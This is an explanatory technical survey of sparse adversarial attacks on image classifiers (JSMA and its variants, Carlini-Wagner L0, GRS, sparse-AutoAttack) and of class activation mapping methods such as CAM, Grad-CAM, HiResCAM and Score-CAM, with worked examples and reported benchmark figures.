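The 97% success rate also varies with the network attacked. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA on two networks of the same type. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on a network with 98.94% test accuracy, but in only 87.3% on a more accurate one (99.49%), where it changed about 45 pixels on average. The 96.7% figure comes from only 1,000 images.

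### Variants that change what the map rewards

JSMA needs a target class and a direction (raising or lowering pixel values) chosen in advance, and both choices affect how many pixels it changes. Wiyatno and Xu remove first the need for a target class, then the need for a direction. Their non-targeted version uses the same maps to lower the true class's score and stops at any misclassification. Maximal JSMA compares all pairs of pixels, all classes and both directions at every step, and makes the change with the highest saliency. It also records earlier changes so that it does not alternately raise and lower the same pixel.

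On the digits, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for the original and 18.8 for the non-targeted version. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the original, with 19.1 changes against 15.5. But the comparison favors the original, because its figures are for the easiest target for each image, which an attacker can find only by trying every target.

Another weakness is that the sum b gives every class other than the target the same weight. Suppose a pixel lowers eight classes with very low scores at a rate of 1 each and raises the leading class at a rate of 5. Then b is −3 and the pixel passes, although changing it strengthens the class that the target has to overtake. This cannot happen when there are only two classes, as in the four-pixel example.

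Combey and colleagues correct it in weighted JSMA by multiplying each rate by the current probability of its class:

b = sum of P(k) · (rate of class k) over all classes k other than t

If the leading class has a probability of 0.9 and the eight other classes have almost none, b becomes about +4.5 and the pixel drops out. The weights come from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability, which is (1 − P(t)) · a − b, with b as just defined. The rates in Wiyatno and Xu's version with probabilities contain the same weights, which probably also explains why it needed so few pixels on ordinary networks.

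Taylor JSMA also multiplies each rate by 1 − x, the amount the pixel can still brighten. In the four-pixel example, this removes pixel 1 from the map. For pixel 4, it gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for t and 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 for s (before weighting), which are exactly the changes the attack produces. But it still predicts no gain for t from brightening pixel 2, when the real gain is 2.

Both corrections improve the attack. On the MNIST test images, the original succeeded 87.3% of the time, the weighted version 97.0% and the Taylor version 98.7%, changing an average of 44.6, 38.1 and 35.5 pixels respectively. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were 84.9%, 95.0% and 97.0%. Each step takes about as long as before, so the new versions are faster mainly because they need fewer steps. Attacking 1,000 digits took 3,964 seconds with the original and 2,797 with the Taylor version.

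Training on attacked images gave limited protection. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000 images made by the original JSMA to the training set, that attack's success rate fell to 77.9%, but the Taylor version still succeeded in 85.1% of attempts.

### FastJSMA and the random-pixel test

All of these versions search over pairs, which keeps them from running on large images. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) drops the pairs and replaces the Jacobian with two gradients. The first measures how to suppress the class that the network currently predicts, and the second measures how to excite all the others. FastJSMA scales each gradient by its average size, gives the first extra weight, adds the two, and changes the values with the largest totals one at a time.

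The attack is untargeted, but it uses likely wrong classes as guides. It tries the highest-ranked ones in turn, up to about the square root of the number of classes (ten for CIFAR-10), boosting one in the first gradient on each try. It returns the first result that changes the prediction.

Most of the saving must come from no longer choosing pixels in pairs, because the original map also needs only two gradients. Its b is the gradient of a single quantity, the sum of the other class scores. FastJSMA's map differs by adding the two effects instead of multiplying them, so a pixel with a strong effect of one kind can still rank high. Both gradients contribute to the attack. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 35.8% of the time with the suppressing gradient alone, 30.7% with the exciting gradient alone, and 44.0% with both.

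Gao and colleagues compared the attacks on 18-layer networks, allowing changes to 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 196 on ImageNet. As a control, they also changed pixels at random.

| Images | Attack | Success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 0.003 ms |
| | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 ms |
| | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11.8 ms |
| | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8.6 ms |
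| CIFAR-100 | Random pixels | 15.31% | 0.003 ms |
| | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 0.75 ms |
| | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61.2 ms |
| | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51.1 ms |
| ImageNet | Random pixels | 2.97% | 0.008 ms |
| | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7.9 ms |

FastJSMA matches the original's success rate but takes only 2.9% as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% as long on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the older versions ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Attacking random pixels on CIFAR-100 succeeds a third as often as FastJSMA, so the saliency map accounts for about 30 percentage points of FastJSMA's 45% success rate. On ImageNet, the map accounts for nearly all of the success.

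The rates are shares of all test images, including those that the network got wrong before the attack. Gao and colleagues describe success as misclassification after the change, which would count those images automatically, but they define the goal of the attack as a change from the network's own prediction, which would not. They do not state the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. The row for random pixels suggests that the second definition applies. An 18-layer network of this kind typically misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation images, so if those counted automatically, random pixels would score about 30%, but they score 3%. The figures are therefore best read as the share of predictions that changed, which may include a few that changed from wrong to right.

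### Attacks that start from too many pixels

Unlike JSMA, which adds changes to an unaltered image, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with an altered image and removes changes. It first uses their L2 attack to find an adversarial example that may alter every pixel slightly. It then identifies the pixels whose changes contribute little, fixes them at their original values, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. This repeats until the remaining pixels are just enough to fool the classifier. The final set is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, but each round can correct the size of all the remaining changes, which JSMA never does.

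*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented this as the first published attack to cause targeted errors on ImageNet with an L0 limit. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), notes that it also beat JSMA in success and in the amount of change on the smaller datasets. The drawback is time. Combey and colleagues compared untargeted versions of the attacks on 1,000 images of German traffic signs, which have 32 × 32 pixels in color:

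| Attack | Success | Average L0 distance | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 1 hour |
| Taylor JSMA, non-targeted | 96.9% | 15.9 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 2.1 hours |
| Maximal JSMA with weights | 99.4% | 15.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.8% | 13.6 | 72 hours |

The best variants of JSMA come within about two changes of Carlini and Wagner's attack here and take a small fraction of the time. The gap was wider for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where the average L0 distance was 25 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, measured on only 100 images, and 37 for the Taylor version of JSMA. For one image and all nine targets, Carlini and Wagner's attack took over an hour and a half, and the Taylor version took 100 seconds.

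Running times like these are comparable only within one study. When Combey and colleagues ran the original JSMA on 1,000 digits, it took 3,964 seconds processing them one by one and about 250 seconds processing them in one batch.

The one-pixel attack showed that changing a single pixel can be enough to fool a classifier. It uses an evolutionary search, which tries many candidate pixels and colors, keeps the better ones and varies them, without needing a gradient. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the changed pixel is often visible because the whole change is concentrated in it. Most later attacks allow more pixels to change to get a higher success rate or fainter changes.

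Heshmati and colleagues' own attack, ATOS, also begins with changes spread over the image and thins them out. The difficulty with L0 distance is that it is a count, so it has no useful gradient. ATOS replaces the count with a smooth function, in which a pixel whose color values change by r, g and b contributes

1 − exp(−(r² + g² + b²) / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, a change of 0.3 in one color value contributes only 0.04, so many small changes add little to the total. With σ = 0.05, the same change contributes almost exactly 1, as it would in a true count. ATOS halves σ ten times during the attack while also pushing the network toward the wrong class. A gradient method can follow this gradual change, but it could not make progress on the count itself.

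ATOS fooled a small CIFAR-10 network on every image by changing 6 pixels on average, or 16 when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. This took about 0.03 seconds per image. On ImageNet, fooling a 152-layer network took 98 pixels, or 396 for the least likely class, and about 5.5 seconds per image. Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS consistently needs the fewest pixels, but in their untargeted attacks on a vision transformer it changed 211, while two older attacks changed 170 and 142. The attack that changed 142 failed on 0.1% of the images.

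### How far a gradient can be trusted for a full pixel change

As of late 2026, researchers no longer use JSMA to measure robustness to sparse attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lists it among the first methods and compares newer ones, which can change up to a fixed number of pixels and give each any color. The usual standard is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines three attacks and succeeds on an image if any of them does. The table shows the percentage of images that ordinarily trained networks still classified correctly after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

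| Attack | How it chooses pixels | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | In the order of a gradient map of the original image | 61.1 | 42.2 |
| σ-zero | Minimizes a smooth version of the count | 26.7 | 5.7 |
| Sparse PGD (projected) | Follows the gradient at every step | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Sparse-RS | At random, keeping only changes that help | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| GRS | At random with a bias from the gradient, keeping only changes that help | 6.0 | 3.3 |
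| Sparse-AutoAttack | Two versions of sparse PGD, and Sparse-RS | 5.7 | 2.6 |

This comparison does not include JSMA. The most similar attack in it is GreedyPixel, which also sets pixels one after another by gradient saliency but, unlike JSMA, does not recompute its saliency map after every change. GreedyPixel is the weakest attack in the CIFAR-10 column by a wide margin. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradient, causes nearly every image to be misclassified by changing five pixels.

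FastJSMA's results allow a rough comparison between JSMA and GRS. Non-targeted FastJSMA had a success rate of 44% on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network when it changed eight pixels. On a similar network, GRS changed five pixels and left only 6% of images correctly classified. The networks and the rules for changing colors differ, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap. FastJSMA is much faster, however. It needs about a third of a second for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while GRS takes 138–166 seconds and the three parts of sparse-AutoAttack take 527–699. That makes FastJSMA useful for producing many adversarial examples quickly, but not for showing that a network is robust, since a weak attack makes any network look safer than it is.

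As pixel 2 illustrated, the weakness arises because the gradient describes small changes, while these attacks make the largest change a pixel allows. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error. If the gradient can change at a rate of up to λ as one pixel's color changes, and the image has C color channels, the predicted effect of changing that pixel can be wrong by as much as λC/2. The prediction is reliable only where it is large compared with this amount.

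To see how often that is the case, the study stopped attacks partway and tried every possible next pixel. It compared the actual change in the network's margin, the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, with the change the gradient predicted. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, slightly negative on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two of the ImageNet networks, changing the top 0.1% of pixels should have reduced the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it increased the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. The predictions were worst for the pixels with the largest gradients, which are the ones JSMA would try first.

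The gradient was better at ranking pixels that an attack had already changed than pixels it had not. On four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for undoing a change, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. This may partly explain why Carlini and Wagner's attack, which removes pixels from the set to be changed, changed fewer pixels than JSMA, which adds them.

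GRS, the attack the study proposes, uses the gradient in line with these measurements. At each step it swaps some changed pixels for new ones. It follows the gradient's ranking closely when choosing which pixels to drop but only loosely when choosing which to add, and it sets each new pixel to the extreme color given by the signs of the gradient. It then runs the network and keeps the swap only if the attack has made progress. This check matters most. Without it, GRS failed on 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images. JSMA has no such check and makes every change its saliency map selects, without ever reversing one.

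## Class activation mapping and the evidence held in feature maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) measures how much evidence for a class the network's detectors have already found at each position of the image, whereas gradient maps and JSMA describe what would happen if a pixel changed. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks that end in global average pooling. In these networks, swapping the order of two sums is enough to derive the map.

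### Dividing a class score among positions

Let A_k(i) be the response of detector k at position i of the last feature maps, and w_k the weight that a class gives to detector k. The network adds up each feature map over its positions, multiplies each total by the class's weight, and adds up the results:

S = [sum over k] w_k · ([sum over i] A_k(i))

(Sums stand in for averages here, as in the four-pixel classifier. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the constant that a final layer usually adds.) The order of the sums doesn't affect the total, so the same score is

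S = [sum over i] ([sum over k] w_k · A_k(i))

The part in parentheses is one number per position, and these numbers form the class activation map:

M(i) = [sum over k] w_k · A_k(i)

Each value in the map is one position's contribution to the class score, and the values sum exactly to that score. A value is negative where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it.

In the four-pixel classifier, the weights are 2 and −1 for class s, and 0 and 2 for class t.

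| Pixel | A1 | A2 | CAM of s | CAM of t | Gradient of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Sum | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | |

The CAM of s is (1, 1.8, 0, 1.6). It gives 0 to the blank pixel, which tied for first in the gradient map. Pixel 1 is the brightest but ranks below pixels 2 and 4 because it also activates the detector that counts against s. The CAM of t uses the same feature maps with different weights, and pixel 1 ranks first in it.

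The maps of photographs also depend on the class. In one picture of a domed building from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. The maps highlight the head of a hen or a briard (a breed of sheepdog) and the plates at the ends of a barbell. When Zhou and colleagues used the network's features to classify actions, the map for brushing teeth highlighted the toothbrush rather than the person. The highlighted parts are those that best distinguish a class from the others, and they often cover only a fraction of the object.

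### Grad-CAM: estimating the weights from gradients

Many networks do not have the right structure for CAM. VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network, passes its last feature maps through several fully connected layers, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 detectors followed by average pooling, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million images. In most cases, classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points.

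Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, left the network as it was and estimated the missing weights. Their method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of the last feature maps, which takes only a short backward pass because it stops well before the pixels. It then averages each feature map's gradient over all Z positions:

a_k = (1/Z) · [sum over i] ∂S/∂A_k(i)

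These averages replace CAM's weights, and a final ReLU sets negative totals to zero:

L(i) = max(0, [sum over k] a_k · A_k(i))

In a network with global average pooling, the score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. Raising any cell of feature map k by 1 raises the score by w_k/Z, so the gradient is w_k/Z at every position, and so is its average. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. Rescaling the map for display cancels the division. The four-pixel classifier uses sums instead of averages, so its averaged gradients for s are 2 and −1, and Grad-CAM again gives (1, 1.8, 0, 1.6).

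Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only evidence in favor of the class. They argue that negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the error in locating objects on ImageNet with one guess per image rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But after the ReLU is applied, the map no longer adds up to the score, and a reader can't tell a region that counts against the class from one that is irrelevant. Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers some of this information. In a picture of a cat and a dog, it produces a map of the regions whose removal should make the network more confident of the class.

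Another of their tests shows the limits of judging maps by how well they locate objects. Replacing every gradient with its absolute value lowered the error to 58.19%, although the maps looked somewhat worse. The absolute value discards the difference between evidence for and against a class, but most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class, so losing this difference hardly raises the error.

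Grad-CAM needs only an output with a gradient, so it also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. When one question-answering network was given a question about the color of a fire hydrant, Grad-CAM highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for the answer "yellow".

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the coarse map by guided backpropagation to get a sharp picture called Guided Grad-CAM. For a tiger cat, it shows the stripes and pointed ears. However, those details have the weaknesses of guided backpropagation, and only the choice of region comes from the evidence for the class.

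### Locating objects on ImageNet

Both methods became popular partly because they located objects better than gradient maps did. Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Selvaraju and colleagues did the same with a threshold of 15%. An image counts as an error unless one of the allowed guesses has the right class and a box that overlaps the object enough. The figures are for ImageNet's validation images.

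| Network | Map | Error, one guess | Error, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet-GAP (modified for CAM) | CAM | 56.40% | 43.00% |
| GoogLeNet | CAM | 60.09% | 49.34% |
| GoogLeNet | Gradient | 61.31% | 50.55% |
| VGG-16 modified for CAM | CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% |
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% |

The usual comparison is between CAM's localization error of 43.00% on a modified GoogLeNet and the gradient method's 50.55% on the original. CAM also works directly on the original GoogLeNet, which already has average pooling, but its error there is only 1.2 points lower than that of gradients. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers to make the modified version, which gave it feature maps of 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. They attribute the original network's poorer result to its coarser grid, although the modified network also had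 an extra layer and further training.

The comparison on VGG-16 is fairer to gradients, since both maps describe the same unmodified network. Grad-CAM's error was about five points lower, even though the gradient maps used GraphCut's color matching. Grad-CAM also did slightly better than CAM with one guess and slightly worse with five. Part of any such difference comes from classification, because a wrong class counts as an error even if the box is right. The version of VGG-16 modified for CAM classifies less accurately.

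The type of pooling used in training also affected localization. Average pooling lets every part of an object that activates the right detectors raise the score, whereas max pooling counts only the strongest response. A GoogLeNet trained with max pooling classified about as well as GoogLeNet-GAP but had a localization error of 45.26% with five guesses.

On the test images, CAM's error was 42.9%, which fell to 37.1% when Zhou and colleagues chose boxes using rules they had adjusted on the validation set. Networks trained on object positions had lower errors, 34.2% for the older AlexNet and 26.7% for a GoogLeNet.

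Good localization scores do not show that class activation maps are faithful. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that a correct map gets a poor localization score if the network relies on an object's surroundings.

### From a coarse grid to a smooth heatmap

For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 × 7 feature map covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Software stretches the map's 49 values to 50,176 by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighboring values. This blending produces the rounded edges of a typical CAM heatmap, so the edges do not show where the object ends or which pixels within a cell mattered.

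Interpolation also hides that each cell can draw on a large part of the image. A bright spot on a dog's head means only that the evidence ended up in the cell there, and some of it may have come from the dog's body or the background.

Thin and small objects suffer most. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network that outlines objects, and it missed some bicycles, probably because their frames are too thin for a 14 × 14 grid. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, give a rule for when this will happen. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about

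n = ρ · H · W

cells of an H × W feature map. After interpolation, the map's highest point is always at the center of a cell. An object narrower than a cell can lie between two centers, in which case no choice of weights puts the peak on it. To be sure of containing a center, the object has to span two cells in each direction, or about four cells in all.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the rule on brain scans with outlined tumors. Pituitary tumors covered 1.41% of the image on average, which is 0.90 cells of the network's 8 × 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's peak was inside the tumor in 1.3% of these scans. For meningiomas, which covered 2.98 cells, the peak was inside the tumor in 46.9% of scans. Gliomas were almost as large, at 2.47 cells, but the peak was inside the tumor in only 9.4% of scans, so size is not the only factor. The researchers suggest that the network may recognize gliomas partly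 by changes in the surrounding tissue.

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM maps made from them locate objects progressively worse. The detectors in these layers respond to local patterns such as edges, which give little evidence of the class until later layers combine them.

### When averaging the gradients misleads

Averaging the gradients of a feature map loses nothing in a network with global average pooling, because they are all equal. A fully connected layer can weight each position differently, so the average can be badly wrong. For example, if a feature map has two positions, A = (1, 2), and the class score is 3·A(1) − A(2), the same feature raises the score at position 1 and lowers it at position 2.

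| Position | Response | Gradient | Effect on the score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The gradients 3 and −1 average to 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged and highlights position 2, even though that position lowers the score. The final ReLU doesn't remove this error, because both values in the map are positive.

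Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each response by its own gradient:

M(i) = [sum over k] ∂S/∂A_k(i) · A_k(i)

This gives (3, −2), which adds up to the score of 1. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in this sense for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer. In such a network the gradient at each cell is the weight of that cell, so the products are the terms that the network adds up to compute the score (apart from a constant). HiResCAM also reduces to CAM in networks with average pooling, so the choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM makes no difference for the last feature maps of a standard ResNet. It matters for VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, but neither method has a guarantee there.

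The guarantee also applies only to cells of the feature maps. HiResCAM correctly divides the score among these cells, but it doesn't show which parts of the image influenced each cell's value.

To compare the two maps in practice, Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet and DenseNet without average pooling on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with objects of 20 classes. They measured how far each map was from the true division of the score. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, which follows from the proof. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

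Grad-CAM's maps also tended to be larger. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each one. They judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger for most classes (for dogs, 71% of the time against 14%) and usually more focused on the object. Its maps also overlapped slightly more with outlines of the objects (for the ResNet, 31.8% against 29.1%). A map that spreads beyond the cells the network relied on can look better and score higher because it covers more of the object, even though it is less faithful. This spreading was harmful in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs.

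### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM: other ways to choose the weights

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to fix another effect of averaging. Grad-CAM may highlight only one of several dogs in a picture, or only part of a single snake's body. The paper illustrates the cause with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells respond to parts of an object. If the gradient is 1 at those cells and 0 elsewhere, the averages are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The parts that occupy fewer cells therefore almost vanish from Grad-CAM's map, although the network is equally sensitive to all of them.

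Their method keeps only the positive gradients and multiplies each by a factor α before adding them up. In its usual implementation, the factor for a cell with gradient g is

α = 1 / (2 + g · [sum of the feature map's responses])

In the example, if the responding cells have a value of 1, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which makes the small parts clearly visible.

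This works because the example's gradients are large. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, measured the factors in VGG-16 and found that the second term in the denominator is usually small. For one typical image, most values of that term were between −0.2 and 0.15, so α stayed between about 0.48 and 0.53. They found the same pattern over 10,000 images. If the example's gradients were 0.01, the weights would be in the ratio 7 : 2 : 1, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 7.5 : 2 : 1.

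So in practice Grad-CAM++ is close to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed, and Lerma and Lucas attribute its better results to their removal. They also object that the derivation of the factors treats them as constants, although they depend on the feature maps. This is like solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x. The formula is also unstable, because the factors become extremely large in magnitude when the denominator is close to zero. The most extreme factor in their test was about −1.4 million.

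Removing negative gradients has a drawback, as the four-pixel classifier shows. The second detector lowers s, so this step excludes it from the map, which is then proportional to (1, 0.9, 0, 1). Pixel 1 now ties with pixel 4 for the highest value, although it adds less to the score than either pixel 2 or pixel 4.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients, for two reasons. Gradients vanish where a detector's response has leveled off, and a feature map with a large averaged gradient may contribute little to the score. In the paper's example, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight covered an animal's head, but keeping only that region of the image raised the class score less than keeping either of two other regions.

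Their method therefore measures each feature map's weight directly. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the region where the feature map is active stays visible. It then runs the network on the masked image and records how much higher the class score is than for a baseline image. A softmax over these differences gives the weights for the usual weighted sum.

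These weights reflect the effect of showing a region, but a softmax cannot produce a negative number. In the four-pixel classifier with a black baseline, s scores 4.22 when the image is masked with A1 and 2.12 when it is masked with A2. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.89 and 0.11, and the map becomes about (1, 0.80, 0, 0.93). The detector that counts against s gets a positive weight because the bright pixels it lets through also activate the first detector. As a result, the map ranks pixels 1, 2 and 4 in the reverse of their true order in the CAM.

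Wang and colleagues tested the maps by hiding the half of each image that a map ranked lowest. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the class's predicted score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favors Score-CAM, which sets its weights by similar masking. Score-CAM is slow because it runs the network once for every feature map, and in Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' timings it took about eight times as long as Grad-CAM.

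*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines Grad-CAM and Score-CAM because their maps have opposite flaws. Grad-CAM's are often noisy and incomplete, while Score-CAM's cover more of the object but blur its boundary. The method removes the weakest values from the Grad-CAM map and adds the Score-CAM map, weighting each by the class score that its region produces. It then merges this sum with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel, moving toward the larger value where they agree and toward the average where they don't. Dekdegue and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier variants in masking tests. But covering the whole object is a goal for localization, not explanation, since a map explaining a network that recognizes a dog by its head should leave out the tail.

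### LayerCAM and SVD-Fusion CAM: using finer grids

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, address the coarse grid by making usable maps from earlier layers and combining them with the map of the last one. As *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes, LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient instead of the average. It resembles HiResCAM in this, but it sets negative gradients to zero first:

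M(i) = max(0, [sum over k] max(0, ∂S/∂A_k(i)) · A_k(i))

This gives (3, 0) in the hard case with two positions, correctly leaving out the position that lowers the score. In the four-pixel classifier it gives (2, 1.8, 0, 2), which again ignores the second detector and overstates pixels 1 and 4. *Poly-CAM* (2022) also combines several layers but avoids gradients, which keeps gradient noise out of its high-resolution maps.

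SVD-Fusion CAM changes both the weights and the choice of layers. It puts all the gradients of a layer in a table with one row per position and one column per feature map. A singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of patterns, each of which is a set of position weights multiplied by a set of feature-map weights. The patterns are ordered by how much of the table they account for. The method keeps only the first one to three and multiplies the responses by their sum.

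Grad-CAM replaces the gradient table with a single pattern that is flat over the image, while HiResCAM keeps the entire table. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that their table is closest to the full gradient among all tables made of a given number of patterns, so Grad-CAM's flat pattern can never be closer than the best single pattern. If the layer leads directly into average pooling, the gradients are flat and all three methods agree, so any improvement must come from an earlier layer.

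The table below compares the methods on brain scans and on PASCAL VOC. Lift is the share of the map's total that falls on the object, divided by the share of the image the object covers, so a uniform map scores 1. The other figure, the pointing game, is how often the map's peak falls on the object.

| Map | Brain scans: lift | Brain scans: peak on tumor | VOC: lift | VOC: peak on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
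| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 1.37 | 84.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 2.19 | 25.8% | 1.72 | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% |

Adding a finer layer helped most where the objects were small, as the four-cell rule predicts. In VOC, a second layer added 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. It did not help a method that gives each feature map a single weight, where the peak was on the tumor in 20.5% of scans with one layer and 18.7% with two. LayerCAM's figures come from the last layer alone, which is not how its developers meant it to be used. Its maps also hardly change when the classifier's final weights are random, so its good result for tumors is weak evidence that it explains the network.

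Dropping the weaker patterns in the gradient table concentrates SVD-Fusion CAM's map, which helps it locate the target. The map does not follow the gradient more closely than HiResCAM's does, since the first pattern accounts for only 30–35% of the table, measured by its squared entries, and HiResCAM uses the whole table. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues removed or restored pixels in the order of each map, SVD-Fusion CAM had no reliable advantage over HiResCAM. Someone who wants to find a small tumor has reason to prefer SVD-Fusion CAM, but HiResCAM on a suitable network explains a score at least as faithfully.

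### Maps for vision transformers

A vision transformer's patch vectors form a grid, which is 14 × 14 for a 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16 × 16 patches. Each component of these vectors, taken across the grid, can serve as a feature map, and Grad-CAM then works as before.

If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch vectors from the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are all zero. Grad-CAM therefore has to use the patch vectors from before the last self-attention layer, where they can still affect the class token. Some transformers average the patch vectors instead of using a class token, and the original derivation of CAM applies to these models.

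With a class token, averaging the gradients over positions is open to the same objection as in a network with a fully connected layer, because the class token draws more on some patches than on others and so the gradients differ between positions. The components of the patch vectors can also be negative, which makes them harder to interpret as the strength of a response. Since patches exchange information in every earlier layer, a patch's vector in a late layer may hold evidence from a distant part of the image.

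In a transformer's self-attention, each vector's new value is a weighted average over all the vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. The class token's weights for the patches can be read as a simpler saliency map, but they are not specific to any class. A small example with one attention layer and two patches shows this. The class token gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch with a dog and 0.4 to a patch with a cat. The "value" columns show what each patch would add to a class score if it had all the weight.

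| Patch | Attention | Value for "dog" | Added to "dog" | Value for "cat" | Added to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Cat | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.8 | | 0.6 |

The attention map is (0.6, 0.4) for every class. It is wrong as an explanation of "cat" because it favors the patch that lowers the "cat" score. Attention determines how much of each patch reaches the class token, but whether that raises or lowers a class's score depends on the patch's content and the classifier's weights. The columns of added amounts account for all three. They are the counterpart of CAM for this one-layer network, with an attention-weighted average instead of an equal one.

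Real transformers have many layers, and each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for language models in 2020, combines them all. It averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix, because each vector is also carried forward unchanged and added to the layer's output:

R = (½A_L + ½I) · … · (½A_2 + ½I) · (½A_1 + ½I)

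Here A_1 to A_L are the averaged attention tables of the L layers. The class token's row of R estimates how much each original patch contributed to it. Suppose that patch 2 attends only to patch 1 in the first of two layers, and the class token attends only to patch 2 in the second. The last layer's attention alone would attribute the whole contribution to patch 2. Rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token itself, which accounts for the information patch 2 carried from patch 1.

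Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to show where their vision transformer attends. Rollout uses only attention weights, so it has the same weakness as a single attention map. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, it produces one map for both. Rollout also ignores the other calculations in each layer and treats all heads as equally important.

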